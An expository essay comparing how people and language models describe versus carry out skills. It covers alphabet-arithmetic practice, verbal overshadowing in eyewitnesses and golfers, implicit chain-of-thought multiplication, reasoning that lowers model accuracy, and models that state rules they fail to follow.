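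Rickard also found signs of such a mixture in Logan's letter data. Logan's curves predicted times that were too short in the middle of practice and too long towards the end, most clearly for +4 and +5. Logan had noticed the misfit. He attributed the break in the +5 times, which came after about 24 presentations, to people deliberately memorising the hardest problems. When he fitted separate curves before and after the break, the typical error for true equations fell from 206 to 90 milliseconds. People therefore do seem to have switched to memory for +5, but the switch looks more like a decision than the by-product of repetition that his theory describes.

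### Letters that people had not practised

Testing people on letters they have not practised should help to separate the theories. Someone who had compiled a general rule for moving to the next letter should stay fast on new letters, because the rule works anywhere in the alphabet, while someone who had memorised answers would have to count again. Anderson's theory also allows for rules tied to particular letters, such as a merged step from C to E, and these would not help with new letters either.

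In a thirteenth session, Logan and Klapp switched people to letters from the other half of the alphabet. The extra time per count, which had been close to zero, went back up to about 400 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that practice had not sped up a general counting rule. Practice also helped Rickard's participants little with new problems.

Improvement limited to the practised letters is weaker evidence that people had stopped counting, because counting can also become faster for only certain letters. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic*, gave 48 people only six rounds of practice, so that they would still mostly be counting. People who had practised problems such as B + 5 then answered B + 3 about 282 milliseconds faster than similar problems from an unpractised part of the alphabet. In a second experiment, with another 48 people,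 the advantage was 411 milliseconds. Problems such as D + 3, which start from a new letter but pass through the same stretch of the alphabet, also became 190 milliseconds faster.

Practice had apparently made it easier to run through E, F and G in order. Someone who had practised only from A onwards might count quickly there and slowly from K, and so look like someone who had memorised the answers. A better test combines practised letters with new numbers, so that the letters are familiar but the answer is not. Logan and Klapp did this in another experiment, and Campbell and colleagues report that people's times rose as steeply on these problems as on problems with new letters. Memorised answers explain that result more easily than fast counting does.

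### Did people stop counting?

In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues think that most people never did. They noticed that by the end of Logan and Klapp's experiment, people were solving the +5 problems faster than the +4 problems, so including the +5 problems makes the line much flatter than the other problems would suggest. They repeated the experiment with 19 students over 25 sessions. The table gives the extra time per count, in milliseconds.

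| | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, +2 to +5 | 486 | 45 | – |
| Logan and Klapp, +2 to +4 only | – | about 125 | – |
| Thevenot and colleagues, +2 to +5 | 472 | 163 | 108 |
| Thevenot and colleagues, +2 to +4 only | 536 | 286 | 217 |

Without the +5 problems, even the students' final figure is well above the 115 milliseconds needed to recite a letter, so they had enough time to count. When the researchers trained another group on numbers up to 6, the sudden improvement moved from +5 to +6. People were evidently treating the largest number in the set as special. A race alone cannot produce this, because counting takes longer for +5 than for +4, so +5 should never be quicker if both have the same number of equally fast traces.

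The students also differed from one another. In the first group, six never showed the sudden improvement, and they still took an extra 265 milliseconds per count after 25 sessions. Six others showed it consistently from some session onwards, and the remaining seven showed it intermittently. An average over all of them does not describe how any one student did the task.

These results show that "the slope nearly vanishes" is true of eight people in one experiment and is not a general outcome of weeks of practice. They do not establish that the students were still counting on every trial. If students counted at their original speed on 40% of trials and remembered the answer on the rest, the extra time would be

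0.4 × 536 = 214 milliseconds per count

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. A student who always counted, but more than twice as fast as before, would produce the same figure. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at the spread of each student's times on single problems. A mixture should often produce two clusters, one for counting and one for remembering.

### Skipped checks and lasting rules

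Practice can also change a method without replacing it. In 1996 Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch had people check strings such as E [4] J K L, in which the 4 stands for four missing letters. Mistakes occurred only in the first part, E [4] J, but nobody told the participants this. Longer strings took longer to check at first, but the extra letters made less difference with practice because people learned to ignore them.

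Someone who did this could accurately describe counting from E to J. If she also repeated the instruction to check the whole string, she would be describing a step she had dropped. The surgeons, by contrast, performed steps that they left out of their teaching.

A learner may also keep several methods at once. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, accept that people begin to recall answers as examples repeat, and treat the advantage for repeated problems as some of the best evidence for this. They describe four overlapping ways of solving a problem: by analogy with a studied example, by applying a rule that the person can state, by a production rule, and by recalling the answer to a problem seen before. On this view, a learner may recall the answer to A + 2 but work out H + 4 a moment later.

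This makes the theories less opposed than they seem. Logan wrote that people can probably learn in more than one way, and in another task he found some general improvement on new items. The letter experiments provide evidence that people remember some problems and count faster along familiar stretches, and that some learners memorise deliberately. They do not show that practice merges the steps of a counting rule.

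### What practised people say

The available reports suggest that people notice at least some of these changes. Several of Logan's participants said they had begun to memorise the +5 problems, and their times on those problems changed abruptly. Logan had tried the task himself and remembered answers by using psychologists' names, with A. F. Sanders for A + 5 = F and Gordon Logan for G + 5 = L. In a 1991 study by Compton and Logan, which Thevenot and colleagues describe, people reported relying more on memory as training went on, and more for larger numbers than for smaller ones.

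Unlike Claude, which described the school method, and those of Siegler's children who kept reporting their old method, these people did not keep describing the taught method out of habit. One likely reason is that switching from counting four letters to recalling a name is an obvious change, especially to someone who chose to make it.

But this evidence is thin, because Compton and Logan did not track how reports changed for each number during training. They therefore could not check whether reports of counting gave way to reports of remembering just when the times for that number dropped. Thevenot and colleagues recommend asking about every number in every session. Without such data, we do not know how often practised people report counting on trials where they remember, or the reverse.

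It is also hard to verify people's reports that they remembered an answer. Rickard and Bajic (2003) note that learners who use a memory aid sometimes say that it disappears with practice and the answer just comes to mind. As earlier researchers had pointed out, this does not prove that they have stopped using the aid. Someone who used the name A. F. Sanders to get from A + 5 to F might still be doing so, but too quickly to notice. Logan gives a related reason why practised people have little to report. People can notice each step of a count as it happens, but recalling an answer is a single step with nothing to observe inside it.

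### Networks that lose their written steps

The closest experiment with language models starts from written multiplication. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng and colleagues (2023) wanted models to reason without writing out a chain of thought, which adds about 70 tokens to a five-digit multiplication. They compared this to how people who have thoroughly absorbed a concept go straight to the conclusion. In that first study, they trained one network to predict the internal states of another that had learned to write the steps.

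Deng and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler way by removing the steps gradually during training. In their worked example, 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes each number backwards, starting with the ones, so its full working is 84 + 063 and its answer is 804. It first trains on both the working and the answer. The researchers then delete the working bit by bit and continue training at each stage, until the model has to go straight from the question to 804. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Training on questions and answers alone did not get it beyond four digits.

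This looks like proceduralization, because the model first writes out the steps of a method and later gets the answer without writing them. But the researchers forced this change by deleting the steps from the model's training text, whereas people in the letter experiments could keep counting for as long as they liked, and some apparently did.

The model also could not have succeeded by memorising whole problems. The letter task has only 40 combinations of letter and number, and people saw each one dozens of times. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and far more pairs of nine-digit numbers, so a model that does well on new pairs must calculate. Logan's theory, which explains much of the human result, cannot explain the model's. At most, the model could have memorised small pieces, such as the products of single digits.

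In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai and colleagues analyzed a small network trained by this gradual removal to multiply four-digit numbers. They found that it multiplies pairs of single digits, stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and retrieves the ones it needs for each digit of the answer. They could also read a running total for each digit from the network's internal numbers.

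For 12 × 34, a calculation organised in this way would go as follows:

- ones: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

This calculation also gives 408 and uses the same four single-digit products as the taught method. The taught method combines them into 48 and 360, but neither number appears here, so the network seems to have kept the products and regrouped them by the digits of the answer. A letter learner who still used the order of the alphabet but no longer took one step at a time would have made a similar change.

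Bai and colleagues also trained a network without written steps, giving it a second task of predicting the running total for each digit. It also learned to multiply, so written steps are only one way to get a network to compute useful intermediate results. The successful mechanism is therefore less likely to depend on the particular method in the text.

Neither experiment tests whether a model would still describe the method it was taught, because a network trained only on multiplication cannot describe anything. Researchers could test this by teaching a larger language model an unusual written method, removing the steps in stages, and then asking how it gets its answers. They would need a comparison model that had read about the method but never trained on it, since a description could come from either source. If the trained model described the written steps while its internal calculation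 grouped the products differently, it would have an explain-execute gap with a known training history. Researchers could also train people on the same method and compare, for both people and the model, when they stopped using the method with when they stopped describing it.

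## Golfers and eyewitnesses who do worse after describing

In verbal overshadowing, people do worse at recognising or repeating something they have just described. Most of the human cases so far have instead concerned descriptions that were missing, incomplete or false.

### Witnesses to a staged robbery

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported the effect in 1990. They showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery, then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half of them then spent five minutes writing a detailed description of the robber's face, while the other half did something else. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports that 38% of those who had described him chose correctly, compared with 64%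 of the others. This was surprising because recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later.

Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, explains that he checked the plan without noticing that it reversed the original timing. People described the robber straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes for the lineup. When he learned of the mistake, the team started a second round with the original timing, before analysing any results. The table combines the results of both rounds, from *Registered Replication Report* (2014), with those of two of the 1990 experiments.

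| | Wait before describing | Wait between describing and lineup | Drop in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, first experiment | 20 minutes | none | 25 points |
| 1990, fourth experiment | none | 10 minutes | 22 points |
| 2014, first round | none | 20 minutes | 4 points |
| 2014, second round | 20 minutes | none | 16 points |

The effect is real, since even the 4-point drop, from 31 experiments, was too large to put down to chance. But both waits changed between the two rounds, so we cannot tell which one matters. If the harm fades with time after the description, police who hold a lineup days after interviewing a witness have little to worry about. If it grows with the wait before describing, they should worry, because witnesses rarely give a description immediately. A 1999 study by Finger and Pezdek found less harm when people waited between the description and the test,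 which favours the first possibility. Testing a group that waited 20 minutes before describing and another 20 before the lineup would help settle which wait matters.

It is also unclear whether the witnesses' memories got worse. In the 2014 experiments, witnesses who had described the robber were more likely to say he was not in the lineup, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. They may have become more cautious, since someone who has just struggled to describe a face may feel less sure about choosing one. Lineups without the robber would test this, because cautious witnesses should do better on them.

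Caution does not explain all the earlier results. Both kinds of error increased in the 1990 experiments, and *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes picking the wrong face as the typical error. In one of those experiments, people had to pick someone, and describing the face still made them less accurate.

### Golfers who wrote about a putt

Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, asked whether describing a skill could harm it in the same way. They split 80 golfers into two groups of 40 by their usual scores. According to Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012), in *Novice motor performance*, the better group had played for almost nine years and averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, while the weaker group had played for about six years and averaged 54.6. A very good golfer would take about 36, so neither group consisted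 of experts.

Each golfer practised a 183-centimetre putt until they succeeded three times in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about how they had done it, however insignificant it seemed. The other half rated the pleasantness of words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted again until they had once more succeeded three times in a row.

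Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the weaker golfers. Describing had no measurable effect on the weaker golfers. The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, a news article about the study, says it helped them, but the slight advantage of the weaker golfers who had described their putting could easily have been chance.

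"Twice as many putts" sounds like a collapse, but a moderate loss of accuracy is enough to produce it. If a golfer succeeds on each putt with probability p, the average number of putts needed for three successes in a row is

(1 + p + p²) / p³

A golfer who sinks 67% of putts needs about 7 on average to make three in a row, and one who sinks 50% needs 14. The count also varies widely by chance. A golfer with a 50% success rate has a one in eight chance of finishing in three putts and about a one in seven chance of needing more than 25. With only 20 golfers in each condition, a few unlucky ones could have changed the average considerably.

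### People who had never played golf

Flegal and Anderson suggested that describing a putt draws on declarative memory and disrupts procedural knowledge, which better golfers rely on more. If so, describing should do the most harm to people whose skill is mostly procedural. Chauvel and colleagues tested this prediction with 80 people who had never played golf.

Half of them began 25 centimetres from the hole and moved back in stages to 100 centimetres, so they succeeded on 87% of their practice putts. The rest began at 225 centimetres and moved in to 150, succeeding on only 50%. In earlier studies, people who often missed had tried out ideas about what they were doing wrong, and so built up declarative knowledge. People who rarely missed had less reason to do this. After 160 putts, half of each group wrote about their putting for three minutes while the other half did word puzzles. Everyone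 then took 40 putts from 125 centimetres, with these average numbers of successes:

| | Wrote about putting | Did word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely missed in practice | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| Often missed in practice | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Chauvel and colleagues conclude that describing alters declarative knowledge but not procedural knowledge, the opposite of what Flegal and Anderson's account predicts. They base this on the finding that describing significantly reduced people's improvement since the last round of practice only in the group that had often missed. But in that group, those who later wrote descriptions had been ahead in the last practice round, by 26.3 successes to 24.8, so they had less room to improve. In the final test, writing a description was associated with a loss of 1.7 putts in one group and 1.1 in the other. These losses are too similar to show that describing affects one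 kind of knowledge and not the other, and a direct comparison found no significant difference.

The overall harm was only marginally significant, but the study does cast doubt on many sports teachers' assumption that beginners benefit from describing what they have just done.

The evidence that describing harms a movement skill is much weaker than the evidence about eyewitnesses. Dozens of laboratories have repeated the robbery experiment, and a meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham confirmed the effect for faces. The two golf experiments had 20 people in each condition, and their results differ on who is vulnerable. Flegal and Anderson also cite unpublished work in which describing disrupted the learning of a gymnastics routine.

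Defrasne Ait-Said and her co-authors studied a wider range of ability. They showed 92 people short videos of fencing moves, had half of them describe each sequence, and then asked everyone to pick it out from three similar ones. Describing raised novices' accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowered recreational fencers' accuracy from 93% to 81%. Experts scored 96% with a description and 97% without one, although scores so close to perfect leave little room for harm or benefit.

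An earlier study of wine tasting also found that describing harmed only people of intermediate ability. The usual explanation is that their palate or eye has developed faster than their vocabulary, whereas experts also have the words. Flegal likewise expects that describing a putt would probably not harm the very best golfers. But the fencing study tested whether people could recognise moves, not perform them. The explanation also does not predict harm to complete beginners at golf.

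### What experts remember of a putt

In a 2001 study by Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, expert golfers and novices took at least 70 putts, then wrote down what they remembered of the last one. The experts mentioned about two fewer steps about mechanics, such as how they gripped and swung the putter, than the novices did. We would expect this if practice had made those steps automatic, as in proceduralization.

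However, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, object to how Beilock and Carr questioned the golfers. Beilock and Carr had told them to imagine that a friend had just walked in, and to describe the putt so that the friend could copy it, which is a request for instructions rather than a memory of one particular putt. An expert might leave out the grip because any friend who plays golf already knows how to hold a putter, much as the surgeons may have left out steps that seemed obvious.

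Arsal and colleagues instead had 52 golfers say their thoughts aloud while putting. The more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less skilled ones, but the number of thoughts about mechanics did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups voiced more thoughts on longer putts. These results are evidence against the idea that skilled golfers putt without thinking. Some of their movements could still be automatic, because a golfer can think carefully about the distance and the speed of the ball without being able to say what their wrists did.

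Experienced golfers can putt worse when they think about their movements. In 2002 Beilock, Carr and others asked experienced golfers to notice the exact moment when the club head finished its follow-through. They putted worse than when they had to listen for tones. But Toner and Moran found in 2011 that expert golfers could deliberately correct a fault in their technique without putting any worse. Those golfers chose what to attend to, whereas in the 2002 study the experimenters chose. Attention to technique may therefore hurt putting mainly when it is directed at something the golfer would normally ignore.

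These studies concern attention during a putt, but Flegal and Anderson's golfers wrote between rounds of putting, so the writing could not have distracted them from the stroke. If it harmed their putting, its effect must have lasted into the next round.

### Why describing might do harm

People may do worse because they remember their own words instead of what they saw. A witness who wrote that the robber had a thin nose might then look for a thin nose in the lineup, even if the robber's was ordinary. This fits the finding that witnesses later do better when warned to describe only details they are sure of. But people who give accurate descriptions often do as badly as those who give inaccurate ones. Describing a different face, or even a car, can also make it harder to recognise the original face, although the description contains nothing false about that face.

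Schooler and others therefore proposed that describing changes how people process what they see next. People usually recognise a face by the arrangement of its parts, which is hard to put into words, so a description lists separate features such as eye colour. A witness who is still looking for separate features when the lineup begins is worse at recognising the face. This explains why describing a car could impair face recognition, and why the impairment might fade with time.

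Flegal and Anderson similarly suggest that declarative and procedural memory compete for control in golf. They cite animal experiments in which damage to the medial temporal lobe improved procedural learning. If they are right, describing one skill should also harm other skills learned in the same session.

The third explanation applies mainly to movement. In 1992 Richard Masters proposed that attending to the parts of an automatic skill breaks it back into separate steps, which are slower and less reliable. A golfer who has just written "I kept my left wrist firm" may check the wrist on the next putt. This would explain why describing did less harm to the weaker golfers in 2008, who had less of an automatic skill to break up. It does not explain why novices in the later study did worse after writing, unless the writing gave them bad ideas about how to putt.

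Researchers could separate these explanations by having good golfers describe either their putting or something unrelated, such as a car. If describing the car also made them putt worse, the cause would probably be a general change in processing. If only describing the putt made them worse, researchers could have some of these golfers putt again while counting tones, which would make it hard to monitor their wrists. If those golfers recovered, misplaced attention would be a better explanation than a false memory of the stroke.

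### Language models that reason before they answer

Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024) used this kind of research to look for tasks on which a chain of thought makes language models less accurate. They had models either answer directly or write out their reasoning first on six tasks where thinking in words can make people do worse. The models reasoned before answering, whereas the golfers described putts they had already made and then putted again. The experiment therefore tests the effects of thinking in words rather than those of explaining a finished performance.

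One task used artificial grammars, which are made-up rules for stringing letters together. A simple grammar might require a T, then any number of S's, then an X, so that TSSX is valid and TSXS is not. People who have seen enough valid strings can often recognise new ones without being able to say how, and some studies found that they do worse when they try to state the rules. Liu and colleagues showed models 15 valid strings from a more complicated grammar and asked whether another string belonged with them. Guessing would be right half the time.

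Another task came from the robbery experiment. The model received a picture of a face and had to pick out the same person from five other pictures. The researchers generated faces that matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those features could not identify the right one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | Grammar, direct | Grammar, with reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, with reasoning |
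|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report for grammars, 36.3 points, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on a set of problems where GPT-4o scored 94% without reasoning. Some of that difference may not be due to reasoning, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence that reasoning lowers scores.

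With the faces, all six models tested did worse after reasoning, although two of them were below chance either way. But a model can still process the original picture as it writes, so its record of the face can't have faded as a witness's memory of a robber can. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that as models write long chains of thought about an image, they give more weight to their own text and less to the image. This shift is closer to Schooler's change in processing than to a damaged memory, although a mistaken description in the model's own text could mislead it too.

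Reasoning also did harm on the third task, but there the harm seems to have come from the strategy the model used while reasoning, not from writing as such. Models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list repeatedly with feedback. One feature gave the right category for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly, but needed 12.5 when it reasoned first, because it kept relying on the rule that worked for eight. When the researchers told it to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as without.

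On the other three tasks, the models did not consistently get worse as people do:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements from 53% to 94%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues point out that models have seen a great deal of logic in their training text, whereas the people in the original study had no training in it.
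- People judge better when water will reach the rim of a tilted glass if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. The models had no experience of movement to draw on, and reasoning made no significant difference to them.
- People who had seen 48 facts about four apartments, for four seconds each, chose worse after deliberating than after a distraction. Models could go back to every fact, and reasoning mostly helped. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95%.

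The human results therefore helped Liu and colleagues find tasks where reasoning hurts performance, but did not help them predict which models would do worse or why. They say they are not claiming that people and models work in the same way.

### Tests on newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks on models from 2026. Newer tests of other tasks show smaller and less consistent harm. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested models on the letters in words, found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the easier letter tasks. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared nine models with and without reasoning on questions about video. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of one point when the answer was visible in the current view, and raised it by 3.9 points when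 the model had to combine several views.

Jin and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024 and 2025. They found that reasoning lowered scores by three to five points on locating objects, counting them and answering factual questions about images, but raised scores by six points in mathematics. These tasks are too different from artificial grammars to show that the effect Liu and colleagues found has shrunk, but the results suggest that reasoning in words still makes models worse at some visual tasks.

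None of these studies tested whether a model, like the golfers, does worse at a task after describing how it does it. Researchers could test this by having a model classify strings from an artificial grammar, describe how it did so, and then classify more strings. A comparison model would instead write a passage of the same length about something unrelated. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the description could worsen performance only while it remains in the text the model reads. If the researchers deleted it, performance should recover.

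## Models that state a rule and do not follow it

Amnesic patients can learn to read mirrored words without remembering the practice. In many experiments, language models show the reverse pattern, stating a rule correctly and then failing to follow it. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but misdescribed how it had done so, which is a different kind of gap between explaining and executing.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

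GPT-4o can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that does not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymes, it answers no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

Their argument starts from exams. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly in the same way, so a teacher can learn a lot from the definition alone. Let f*(x) be 1 if x is a correct definition or example of the concept and 0 if it is not, and let f(x) be a person's own verdict. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every way f in which people actually understand the concept,

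f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

This guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. A model that misunderstands haikus in some other way could define them perfectly and still write bad ones.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept they defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether examples fitted it, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The failure rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The models misjudged only about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled the judging rate so that guessing would score 1, which is why it is the highest of the three.

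These rates show that the models were better at defining concepts than applying them, but the same may be true of people, and Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. They think nobody who understood the concept would make some of the mistakes, such as the failed rhyme, but other questions look hard for anyone. In one set, the model had to say whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular psychological bias, and behavioural scientists had decided the right answers. A student who could define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree with them about whether a post showed it.

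The second test avoids this problem by asking each model, in a separate query, to judge its own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, so either the example or the later judgement was wrong, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in under 2%. Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the writing tasks but disagreed with only about 7% of its own examples. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts, but Qwen2-VL seems to have misapplied some concepts consistently, whereas GPT-4o could sometimes recognise its own mistakes.

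### Two cafés and a thousand tourists

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, scored stating and doing separately within the same answer. The questions use a model of competition that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929, in which sellers choose where to stand and what to charge. In one version, two cafés serve 1,000 tourists spread evenly over a district one kilometre square. Each tourist goes to the café with the lower total cost:

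total cost = menu price + t × distance²

where t is how much tourists dislike walking, usually 1. The obvious plan is to move towards the customers, but in this model cafés that stay far apart compete less on price and can both charge more.

Three of the eight questions ask a model to reason backwards from a café's records. The model has to work out what a rival is doing from ten days of locations and prices, detect when a rival changed strategy, or infer a hidden rival's location and price from the café's own sales. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. A model could recognise that the rival was moving away to charge more and still get the rival's next price or the best response wrong.

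GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, each answered the three questions 27 times under each of five sets of instructions. The table shows the published percentages as counts out of 27.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1-mini stated | GPT-4.1-mini carried out | GPT-5-mini stated | GPT-5-mini carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Commit to principles first | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
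| Check answers for contradictions | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Principles, then predictions, then conclusion | 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Argue against the first answer | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini therefore stated the right principle in 37 of 135 answers (27%, which Singh rounds to 30%) and applied it in one. The fourth row shows the condition that closed the gap for GPT-5-mini. Its instructions require the model to write general principles without any numbers from the problem, derive predictions from them, and add no new reasoning in the conclusion.

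The gap closed partly because GPT-5-mini stated the right principle only 7 times, down from 10 with the question only. The 7 correct principles and 7 correct executions also may not have come from the same answers. The published table gives a separate gap rate of 14.8% for this condition, or 4 answers. If that rate counts answers with the right principle but the wrong execution, only 3 of the 7 answers with a correct principle also had correct execution, and the other 4 correct executions came without a correctly stated principle.

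The standard for carrying out a strategy was also strict. On the question about a change of strategy, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 7.7 out of 10 for conclusions and reasoning but was never judged to have carried out the strategy. Singh reports that a human scorer agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5.2 on the scores out of 10, but gives no separate figure for agreement on whether a model stated or carried out a strategy.

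More seriously, some of the records are impossible under the rule the models received. On the last day of the change-of-strategy question, one café charges $35 and its rival $21. The longest possible walk in the district is √2 kilometres, which costs a tourist $2, so every tourist should choose the rival. Yet in the record, 25% of them choose the expensive café. In the hidden-rival question, the café cuts its price from $30 to $25 without moving, and its share of tourists rises by only 13 percentage points. Under the rule, this is possible only if the rival cut its price too. A model that applied the formula exactly would find that the figures did not fit. The questions may therefore have caused some of the failures to carry out a strategy, and the result of one in 135 is weak evidence about what GPT-4.1-mini can do.

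### A new rule and fifteen distractions

The models in the first study learned the definitions from their training text. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead taught models new rules during a conversation. One rule defines an invented operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², so 3 Ω 4 = 6 + 16 = 22. Another reverses the usual order of a command, putting a file's destination before its source. The model is given the rule with one to three examples, followed by 10 to 15 turns of related but misleading material. It is then given a new case and scored only on its first attempt.

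The best of 17 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, followed the rule in 77% of cases, and the worst followed it in 47%. Five doctoral students in computer science were right every time. The five best models scored 93.8% on rules about surface formatting but 60% on procedures that combined several rules. If a model followed each rule independently 93.8% of the time, it would follow three at once in 0.938³, or 83%, of cases. The 60% score suggests that the rules interfered with one another, or that these items were harder in some other way.

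Qin and colleagues call this a test of procedural memory, but it differs from the human kind. The models' weights do not change during the conversation, they get almost no practice, and the rule remains in the text they are reading. The benchmark measures whether a model acts on a declarative rule without a reminder. A model that failed could probably have stated the rule, since it was a few hundred words back, but the researchers did not ask it to. Another experiment suggests that access to the rule was not the main difficulty for the stronger models. When the researchers stored each task's essential information in a separate memory system, DeepSeek-R1 improved mainly on a different part of the benchmark, which measures how a theme in earlier text influences later writing.

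### Does a model keep instructions and calculations apart?

Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, although it could correctly explain how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, calls such failures "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes them to three causes.

First, a model learns what a piece of text means from every context in which it appears, and 9.11 is also a date and a software version. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, the parts of the network that produce a new number cannot multiply exactly, so they memorise patterns during training instead. Third, training rewards a model for predicting both explanations of multiplication and finished multiplications, but does nothing to make it follow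 the explanations when it multiplies.

To support the third point, Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems covering five operations and wrote each in three ways. One was an instruction, such as how to multiply 56 and 76 by breaking a number into parts. The second was the finished calculation, 56 × 76 = 4256. The third was a worded result, in which a worker makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, for a total of 4,256. Zhang recorded how LLaMA2-7B-chat represented each text, averaged the 50 texts in each group, and measured the distance between the averages u and v:

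cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The instructions for different operations were close to one another and far from both kinds of finished calculation. The two kinds of calculation were closer to each other than to the instructions.

However, the texts differ in more than their role. The instructions are explanatory prose, while the other two kinds contain the answer. A model would probably also represent recipes differently from restaurant reviews of the same dishes. Isolating the role would require instructions and calculations of similar length and wording.

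One representation could guide the other even if the distance between them were large. Suppose a model represents text with two numbers, one for the type of text and one for the operation. An instruction to multiply is (3, 1) and a finished multiplication is (−3, 1). The cosine distance between them is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2, but a later layer that reads only the second number gets the same information from both. Testing whether the instruction influences the calculation requires changing the instruction and checking whether the calculation changes.

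The invented operation above comes close to such a test. No model could have memorised many results for a Ω b = 2a + b², so a correct answer has to depend on the stated rule. The best models followed about three quarters of the new rules, so instructions can guide execution. Claude Sonnet 4 also compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly when it used them to illustrate the method it was explaining.

The argument that networks cannot multiply is weak too. Zhang says that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that contains everything a standard language model can solve in one forward pass, but multiplying two whole numbers is inside that class. GPT-2 Small also learned to multiply long numbers without writing any steps, although its training concentrated on that one task.

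Models in 2026 do much arithmetic correctly and write a lot of working code, often by writing out steps or running a program. Zhang treats these methods as workarounds for the limitation and excludes them from the analysis. But a model that writes out a procedure and then follows it is using an instruction to guide its work. Zhang also accepts that models get most arithmetic right and fail unpredictably. This fits an unreliable link between instruction and execution better than a missing one.

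The name is also misleading, because the speaking hemisphere in split-brain patients explained actions without having received the information that caused them, whereas these models can state the rule but do not follow it.

### Patients who say the rule while breaking it

People with damage to the frontal lobes are a closer match. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without trying to raise it. Alan Baddeley described a man who had scissors and string and had been told not to cut yet. He began cutting, and when someone pointed this out, he carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." Duncan and Baddeley recount both cases in *The central executive component of working memory*.

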